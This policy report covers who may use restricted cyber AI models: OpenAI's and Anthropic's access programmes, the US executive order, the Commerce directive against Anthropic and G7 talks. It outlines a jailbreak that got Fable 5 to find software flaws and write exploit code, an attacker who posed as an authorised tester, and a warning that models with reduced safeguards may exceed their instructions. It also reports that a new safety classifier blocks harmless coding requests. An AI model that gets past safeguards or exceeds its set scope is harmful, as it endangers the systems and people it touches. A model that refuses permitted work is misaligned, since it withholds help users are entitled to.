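Organisations accept OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, a contract that requires them to warrant that everything in their application is "true and correct in all respects" and to report any material change. Providing false information or failing to correct outdated information is a material breach. The employee who submits the form states only that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. They also certify that they have authority to sign and have obtained the necessary internal approvals.

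The customer can use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". OpenAI prohibits unauthorised access, credential theft, removal of data, destructive software, social engineering, denial-of-service attacks and help for sanctioned entities or known malicious actors. It permits malware analysis, responsible disclosure of flaws and planning for simulated attacks, provided the work does not enable real harm or target live systems without authorisation. Whether the customer may use a technique such as exploiting a flaw can therefore depend on whether the system's owner agreed. The addendum does not require the customer to show OpenAI the owner's consent before each test.

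OpenAI controls sharing more closely. The customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need. It may not pass its login details to third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities. If it suspects unauthorised use, it must tell OpenAI immediately. The addendum does not say whether employees of a subsidiary count as the customer's own personnel. It mentions affiliates only in a clause where the customer agrees to protect OpenAI's affiliates from legal claims. A multinational would have to check its main services agreement, or ask OpenAI, before giving access to a sister company.

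The addendum also has no rule about where users must be located. A company could give access to an employee abroad without breaching the addendum, though the main agreement, the terms of the company's approval or the law might prevent this. A later section covers which legal limits apply.

The addendum gives OpenAI no right to inspect a customer's systems or records. OpenAI can observe activity on its own service and demand more documents or assurances as a condition of continued access, but it has limited means of discovering what customers do with a finished exploit elsewhere. It can still act on suspicion, because the addendum lets it take any action it considers necessary to protect the safety and security of its services or its business, including suspending or ending access without a refund. The addendum sets no notice period and provides no appeal.

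Financial liability partly compensates for this. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials and must cover third-party claims that result from prohibited use. The main agreement's limits on its liability do not apply. The wording appears to include misuse by a dishonest employee or someone who stole the credentials. This gives a large bank a strong financial reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company with no assets would have little to lose. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a term are exempt.

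OpenAI adds stricter terms for its government programme. Users must be supporting an approved government mission, government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated, and they may not conduct offensive operations. Contractors can take part only within that scope and cannot use the access for their general corporate security or to develop commercial products.

### Early members and partners

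In April OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were financial firms, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Most of the others were technology and security companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI for evaluation.

Large organisations are easier to assess than unfamiliar ones because they have public records, established security teams and reputations to protect. They are also the most able to pay for security without help. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and elsewhere. This support helps with cost and expertise, but an organisation that cannot pass the checks would still need another way to get access.

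Under OpenAI's Cyber Partner Program, approved companies use its models to protect their customers, an exception to the usual ban on serving third parties. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber when OpenAI announced it. By August the wider programme included consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG as well as security companies, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Only the partner has access to the model, and it agrees the boundaries of the work with its customer and reviews the findings.

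This arrangement lets a small hospital benefit from a restricted model without applying to OpenAI, but the partner has to establish that the customer owns the systems it wants tested. OpenAI says partners' safeguards can include identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the job. That wording does not commit every partner to all of them.

OpenAI has published more about what its models find than about how well its vetting works. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. An executive at SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks. These results support the claim that defenders benefit, but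 they do not show whether the checks keep attackers out. That would require figures on rejected applicants, members expelled for misuse and misuse that OpenAI discovered late, none of which appear in the April and August announcements.

### Anthropic's selected group and its later applications

Anthropic instead chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. A provider that chooses members whose work is already well known has good evidence of their identity and competence before it grants access, and does not have to sort through thousands of strangers. However, it can overlook capable defenders it has never heard of, a problem OpenAI hoped to avoid by using objective criteria.

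Security professionals outside the selected group can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program caps the number of approved users per organisation, which limits how many people could gain access through a single mistaken approval when an organisation chooses its own users.

The table compares the routes that accept applications.

| Route | Evidence | What it unlocks | Controls on use | How access can end |
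|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Blue, individual | Government identity document, device signals, physical key, intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models | Automated monitoring and remaining refusals | Loss of required security or plan, or a policy decision; support cannot overrule a failed check |
| OpenAI Red, organisation | Business check, security capabilities, planned work, signed terms | Cybersecurity models and fewer refusals on newer general models | Monitoring, single sign-on, access limited to approved staff | Suspension or termination at OpenAI's sole discretion |
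| OpenAI partner | Approval as a security supplier | Use of Blue or Red in work for customers | Access stays with the partner; other safeguards vary with the job | OpenAI's powers over the underlying Blue or Red access |
| Anthropic verification programme | Application and security attestations; joint review with the US government for the highest tier | Three levels of access for security work | Caps on users in the upper tiers; some attacks barred throughout | Restriction or withdrawal at Anthropic's sole discretion |

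Neither company treats one approval as valid everywhere. OpenAI excludes some regions from its access route for individuals and has discussed its work separately with government bodies in countries including Australia, Canada, France and Germany, according to ITPro.

### Identity, competence and intent

The evidence in these programmes answers different questions about an applicant.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | What remains uncertain |
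|---|---|---|
| Identity document or business check | A real person or company is applying | What they will do with the model |
| Physical security key | Someone holding the approved key is signing in | Whether the person using it is honest |
| Record of finding and fixing flaws | The applicant has useful skills | Whether they will use those skills lawfully |
| Description of planned work | The request suits the tier | Whether the description is true |
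| Signed promises | The applicant accepts the rules and the liability | Whether they mean to comply |
| Requests made after approval | What the user is asking the model to do | Whether the target's owner has agreed |

Providers can verify an applicant's identity partly through outside evidence, such as a government-issued document. They can check competence against published research or software repairs, but this is an ambiguous signal because skilled attackers are competent too. Intent is the hardest to establish because much of the evidence comes from the applicant, who can lie about their plans. An honest applicant can also change their plans after approval.

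A check is useful for screening only if malicious applicants fail it more often than honest ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that an identity check passes 95% of honest applicants and 50% of malicious ones. It would admit 9,405 honest people and 50 malicious ones, so the malicious share would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 189. Asking those who passed to sign a promise to behave would not lower that share if they all signed. The highest tiers would need a more effective identity check. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 from the earlier example, it would have to stop at least 91 of the 100 malicious applicants.

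A signed promise can still discourage misuse if breaking it would be expensive. The unlimited liability in OpenAI's addendum is therefore a better deterrent than a statement of good intentions. Identity checks can also deter people, because they make misuse easier to trace to a named person. Both deterrents are weaker against someone who uses a stolen identity or expects never to face a court.

After admitting a user, the provider can compare their requests with the work they described. A customer approved to review its own code would attract attention if it began attacking unrelated websites. But the hacker in the OALABS case passed as an authorised tester through more than 1,000 sessions, and restricted models permit even more of the requests that might reveal an attack. Providers could check more directly by asking for evidence that the user is allowed to test a particular system, such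 as a contract with its owner. OpenAI said in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

Vetting users does not remove the risk that the model itself will exceed its instructions. In August OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their users or developers intended. It advised customers to run these models in isolated environments, specify which systems they may access and use an automatic review that can block destructive actions. Isolation and review matter as much for honest members as for dishonest ones. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set.

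## How did the US government come to choose who gets access?

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI decided which customers could use their restricted cyber models. The US government began to share in those decisions in June 2026, when President Donald Trump invited developers to choose early users jointly with federal agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. By the end of the month, officials had approved lists of organisations that could use new models before everyone else.

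### What the executive order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers whose models pass the test's threshold. Three agencies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

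The clauses describe a sequence:

1. **The test, section 3(a).** Agencies develop the classified test and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model.
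2. **The enquiry, section 3(b)(i).** A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. **Government access, section 3(b)(ii).** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the developer.
4. **The partners, section 3(b)(iii).** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

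The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could start work on 1 September, and the public might still not have the model in November. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also has no criteria for choosing partners, no procedure for disagreements over the choice and no penalty for a developer that does not take part.

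In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot base such a requirement on section 3, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 leaves intact. The dispute over whether the United States now licenses AI models is partly about this distinction between section 3 and agencies' other powers.

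Section 2 of the order separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations would struggle to get onto a list of major partners.

### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations.

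Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a prompting method that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's concerns reached the administration, which thought Anthropic had not responded to them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

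At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. In the letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what had made that risk urgent. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

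The directive allowed US citizens to keep using both models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with foreign users. Three days later, more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that they hampered efforts to stop attacks (Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026)).

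Anthropic ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government may have had a broader worry, such as someone extending the method to more dangerous tasks.

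The government has described its evidence only in outline. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, took questions about the directive at a congressional hearing in July. A member asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026), and said the department had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. When asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

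Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were good but the model was too dangerous to rely on them, or if it tested the original safeguards only after the directive. Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether either explanation is correct.

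### Two lists on one day

On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the directive in a new letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but it was unclear which ones had been chosen or why, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

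The letter also allowed foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic to use Mythos 5. Two weeks earlier the government had treated every foreign national as a risk, but it now trusted organisations to answer for their staff whatever their nationality, much as OpenAI does with its business customers. Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. It was meant for the general public, whom no list could cover. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

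OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 under restrictions on the same day. This time the government acted before release and through different offices. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

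About 20 companies got the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of the government's part in choosing them differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved their participation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is the better evidence of how the company understood the arrangement, since Altman was explaining to employees what they would have to do, but it does not show whether OpenAI or officials proposed the names.

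Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" until the government made its request. The company judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level in its risk framework. In OpenAI's trials on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some components of an exploit, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

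The preview lasted 13 days. Fortune (2026) reported that during this time Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that OpenAI made many changes. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

### The terms of Anthropic's return

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to:

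- look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic's second commitment extends to models that did not yet exist. For Anthropic, much of the cooperation that the executive order treats as voluntary therefore became a condition of serving foreign customers.

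Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to those models' safeguards, and staff to work with the evaluators. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. Not all of this was a concession, because some of it continued nearly two years of earlier work with federal testers.

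The company also added a new classifier to Fable 5 and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The settlement also affected the public, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The government remained involved in access to Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to the approved US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

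### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework required by section 3 around its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the text with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The executive order makes the test classified, but does not require the government either to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

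Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more relevant to what users will get but leaves less time to fix problems.

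The framework leaves out open models. A list of approved users is pointless for a model anyone can download, but a review before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. If the sources are right, an American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 without going through the process.

The sources could not say who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. It is also unclear whether approval for the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme, which involves a government review, counts towards the federal list.

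Part of the confusion may come from the use of one phrase, "trusted partners", for three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Federal role | Who got access | What is known about selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 list, 26 June | Commerce exempted named organisations from its licence requirement | More than 100 US organisations | They operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Anthropic |
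| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Two White House offices asked for a limited release | About 20 companies | Government approval for each customer, according to Altman's memo |
| Partners under the framework | Agencies and developers select them together | Not public | The order gives two broad aims and no criteria |

Being on one list did not guarantee a company a place on another. The Mythos 5 list applied to a single model, and the GPT-5.6 preview ended within two weeks. Only the framework was designed for repeated use, and the least is known about it.

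In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) of 3 August, five Democratic senators put nine questions to the administration and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. They asked which officials make these decisions and how they tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had also called for publication.

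The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the remaining unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

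### Is it licensing?

Critics say that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it.

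The White House denies that it chooses who gets access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the general release of GPT-5.6. An official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the order's clause on licensing and described all testing and meetings as voluntary (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

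Both sides overstate what the order provides. The official said that the order bars mandatory licensing, but section 3(c) only provides that section 3 does not authorise it. Conner calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order, but Commerce did not rely on section 3 when it acted. A later section discusses whether export control law applies to a hosted model at all. Just Security adds that the disclaimer conceded little, because the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a statute.

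Other officials' statements are harder to reconcile with the White House's account. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as CyberScoop reported. Eight days later, the White House denied granting permission to OpenAI. OpenAI said that government leaders had given it a green light, according to Fortune.

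Kessler's testimony is more important still, because it concerns future releases. A member of Congress doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, who heads the export control bureau (BIS), answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer may be free to refuse a review, but its model could then face restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites one unnamed source who said that Washington had also cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. This is weaker evidence than Kessler's on-the-record testimony.

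The critics' evidence still comes mainly from two cases in a single month, before the framework existed. Anthropic faced a licence requirement, but it came after release and formally covered only foreign nationals. OpenAI received a request, and no order has come to light. These cases show that officials could delay a launch and influence who got a model first, but not that every frontier model since then has needed approval. The White House can point out that no published rule requires a licence before release, but companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse a request.

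The developers' objections are narrower than the critics'. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The five senators also want a statute. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but told the same hearing that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

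If a developer released a covered model without joining the review, the government's response would help show which reading is right. If the government took no action, that would support the White House's claim that the process is voluntary. If Commerce imposed export controls, critics would have evidence of the link between refusal and punishment that they now have to infer. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders might not know that the model was covered.

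## What have governments proposed in the G7 and other forums?

The US directive of 12 June cut off America's allies as well as its rivals. Three days later, leaders of the Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union met in Evian, France. Diplomats there discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners" use the blocked models. The leaders adopted nine joint statements before the summit closed on 17 June, but none is about access to AI models.

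### The talks with Lutnick

The "trusted partners" scheme would have exempted a limited number of partners from the ban on foreign nationals. It came up at the G7's opening dinner on Monday 15 June, and the Financial Times was the first to report it. The Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) relied on three unnamed diplomats. One said several delegates had discussed the idea with US officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had sent Anthropic the directive. Another said the partners could be countries or companies. The third said not to expect a statement.

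Accounts differ on who made the proposal. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that representatives of several member countries raised it with Lutnick. The Financial Times, as summarised by Newsquawk, reported that Lutnick had discussed it with European diplomats, which leaves open who brought it up. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) described the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as leading the talks, and reported that he had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Europeans seem more likely to have proposed it, since Lutnick had cut off their access.

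The White House neither confirmed nor denied the plan. An official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still addressing national security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report.

Several news organisations reported the talks independently, so there is little doubt that they took place. The reports contain much less about the scheme. The table shows what they include on each of the five choices that anyone running a trusted access scheme has to make.

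| Choice | What emerged from Evian |
|---|---|
| Who decides on access | Lutnick was the main US contact, but nobody named a decision-maker |
| Who qualifies | A limited number of countries or companies |
| What they can access | Advanced models from US companies such as Anthropic |
| On what conditions | A cyber-defence purpose, with no published terms |
| How they can lose access | Nothing |

Whether partners are countries or companies would affect who could use the model. If the United States approved a French bank, it could give access to all the bank's staff, including a Brazilian engineer, as it did for staff of the US organisations on the Mythos 5 list eleven days after the dinner. If it instead approved France and exempted French citizens, the engineer would still be a foreign national without an exemption. Approving France could also mean letting the French government choose the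 users and relying on its vetting. The diplomats did not say which of these they meant.

### Why allies wanted access

The main argument was that allies with access to the models could find and fix flaws in their own systems, and so better withstand cyberattacks from rivals such as China. This applies the case for differential access to countries. Anthropic had already been acting on it. Before the directive, according to Arab News, the company had given its Mythos model to organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors including health care, power and water. A trusted partners scheme would have restored the access these organisations had just lost. But Rose and colleagues reported that no European bank had received Mythos, and the EU was still seeking access to study what the model could do.

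Diplomatic sources gave a different reason in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), saying that trusted partners should "exchange innovations" so that China would not catch up with American and European technology. The two reasons lead to different schemes. Cyber defence justifies access for people who protect important systems, such as an electricity company's security team. An exchange of innovations would have to include many more users, because ordinary businesses and research laboratories would need access even if they had no security role. It also implies that Europe gives something in return.

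At a working lunch with leaders and technology executives on 17 June, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to American self-interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said. An attack on a European bank can spread to American banks that trade with it, so the United States has a reason to help protect both. According to Reuters, von der Leyen also praised US efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and compared testing AI with testing aircraft before they fly. She was therefore asking for access without objecting to the checks that had delayed it.

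Macron was more critical. He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described the directive as a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). He wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate first, and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case that failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026).

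A trusted access scheme can't easily settle that complaint, because the power to withdraw access is a defining part of such a scheme. A provider that could never cut off a French user could not respond if someone stole that user's account. A scheme could still address some of Macron's concern by limiting the reasons for withdrawal or by requiring notice except in emergencies. Other heads of state shared the worry about whether they could trust their supplier. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), they repeatedly told Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in private meetings that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Washington was also judging whether it could trust these leaders.

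The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the US government because the potential of these technologies "should be available for all countries". Taken literally, "all countries" goes well beyond a limited list of partners.

President Trump called the lunch "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be careful with it", but he did not publicly promise allies access. In an interview around the end of June, he said Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially", as quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

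### A forum for standards

The executives at the lunch talked more about standards than about lists of partners. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial analysis of their capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

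CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press that participants had discussed a "number of proposals" and that "the consensus was we need something".

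None of the three functions Altman listed involves deciding who may use a model. However, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later told reporters that common standards would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), but he did not explain how.

A testing standard applies to models, whereas a trusted access scheme also has to assess users. If France and the United States agreed on a test and both found that a new model could break into a hospital's network, they would still have to decide whether the hospital's own security team should have it. A shared test might help indirectly. Governments that measure models the same way are more likely to restrict the same ones, and a US official might be more willing to grant access to a country that had accepted American tests. That willingness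 would depend on a political bargain, which Lehane's remark suggests OpenAI expected.

Participants and commentators looked to finance for examples of how a standards body might work. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*, an OpenAI official said Carney had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 group of large economies created the Board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It coordinates national regulators, but its decisions are not legally binding.

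Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary published by the US think tank, prefers a tougher example. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to develop standards against money laundering, and a country that falls short can end up on a blacklist that makes international finance harder for it. The commentary also cites the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose capital rules national regulators enforce. (It credits the G7 with creating that committee after 2008, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The Basel III rules came after the crisis.)

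Brookings wanted controls on the companies as well as the technology. It argued that the executives wanted uniform technical rules mainly because different national laws would split their market, and that governments should accept the offer only if civil society took part and the rules could be enforced. It also suggested using standards to keep computing power and models open to other developers. This would also be a form of access, but it would be meant to protect competition and would not involve vetting users for security.

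### What the leaders adopted

Macron listed the nine statements at his closing press conference. They cover Ebola, cancer, drug trafficking, migrant smuggling and critical minerals, among other subjects. Two contain the AI passages closest to what was discussed at the lunch.

In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), leaders made three requests about frontier AI:

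- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" its opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. They should do so with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7 cyber expert group, through which financial authorities coordinate on cybersecurity, should "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices".
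- Cybersecurity agencies should have more dialogue with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

These requests could help defenders who never get a restricted model. For example, if an American bank used Mythos to find a flaw in payment software, the expert group could help warn authorities in Italy, but it could not give them Mythos. The words "as appropriate" also leave the group free to decide how much to share.

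In the growth statement, leaders also called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This concerns trade in commodities and comes in a passage about energy, fertilisers and the Strait of Hormuz. It could be misread as a promise about AI because Washington had imposed an export restriction on Anthropic's models five days earlier.

The second statement, the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors, contains the summit's most direct language on evaluating models. Leaders wrote that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from sharing data, and from "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". They promised to work with others to support this research. The commitment might lead to a shared way of testing whether a chatbot gives children harmful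 advice, but it does not cover tests of whether a model can hack into a bank.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the sentence without its ending and presents it as part of the summit's cooperation on frontier AI. Readers could easily take the shortened version as a general agreement on evaluating frontier models, because Bitter belongs to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, whose website also hosts many official G7 texts.

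Before the directive, G7 governments had made a broader commitment on assessment methods. In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 (2026) digital ministers agreed to start discussions on making countries' AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. The discussions would include the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, and members of an international network of government bodies that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The ministers also endorsed a revised version of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which companies report how they manage AI risks.

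Comparability is a modest goal. If British and American testers describe their methods in the same terms, each can see what the other measured, but neither country has to accept the other's results or let the other's citizens use a model. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's vetting decisions as its own, would require a separate agreement.

None of these texts creates a right of access. Neither the United States nor any company promised in them to supply a model, and the United States accepted no limit on its power to withdraw one. If Anthropic turned away a European hospital, the hospital could not cite the Evian statements in an appeal.

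### After the summit

Macron announced more at his press conference than the leaders had put in writing. He said they would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies over the coming months, to set common standards and share information on what frontier models meant for security. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September. Macron described the platform's purpose as keeping frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and other dangerous users, but did not promise that its members would get the models. His account is good evidence of what France wanted and believed it had secured, but the other leaders did not sign it.

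The problem that had prompted the talks became less urgent on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted its controls and trusted partners no longer needed an exemption from them. But the department could reimpose the controls, and allies had no more protection against that than before the summit.

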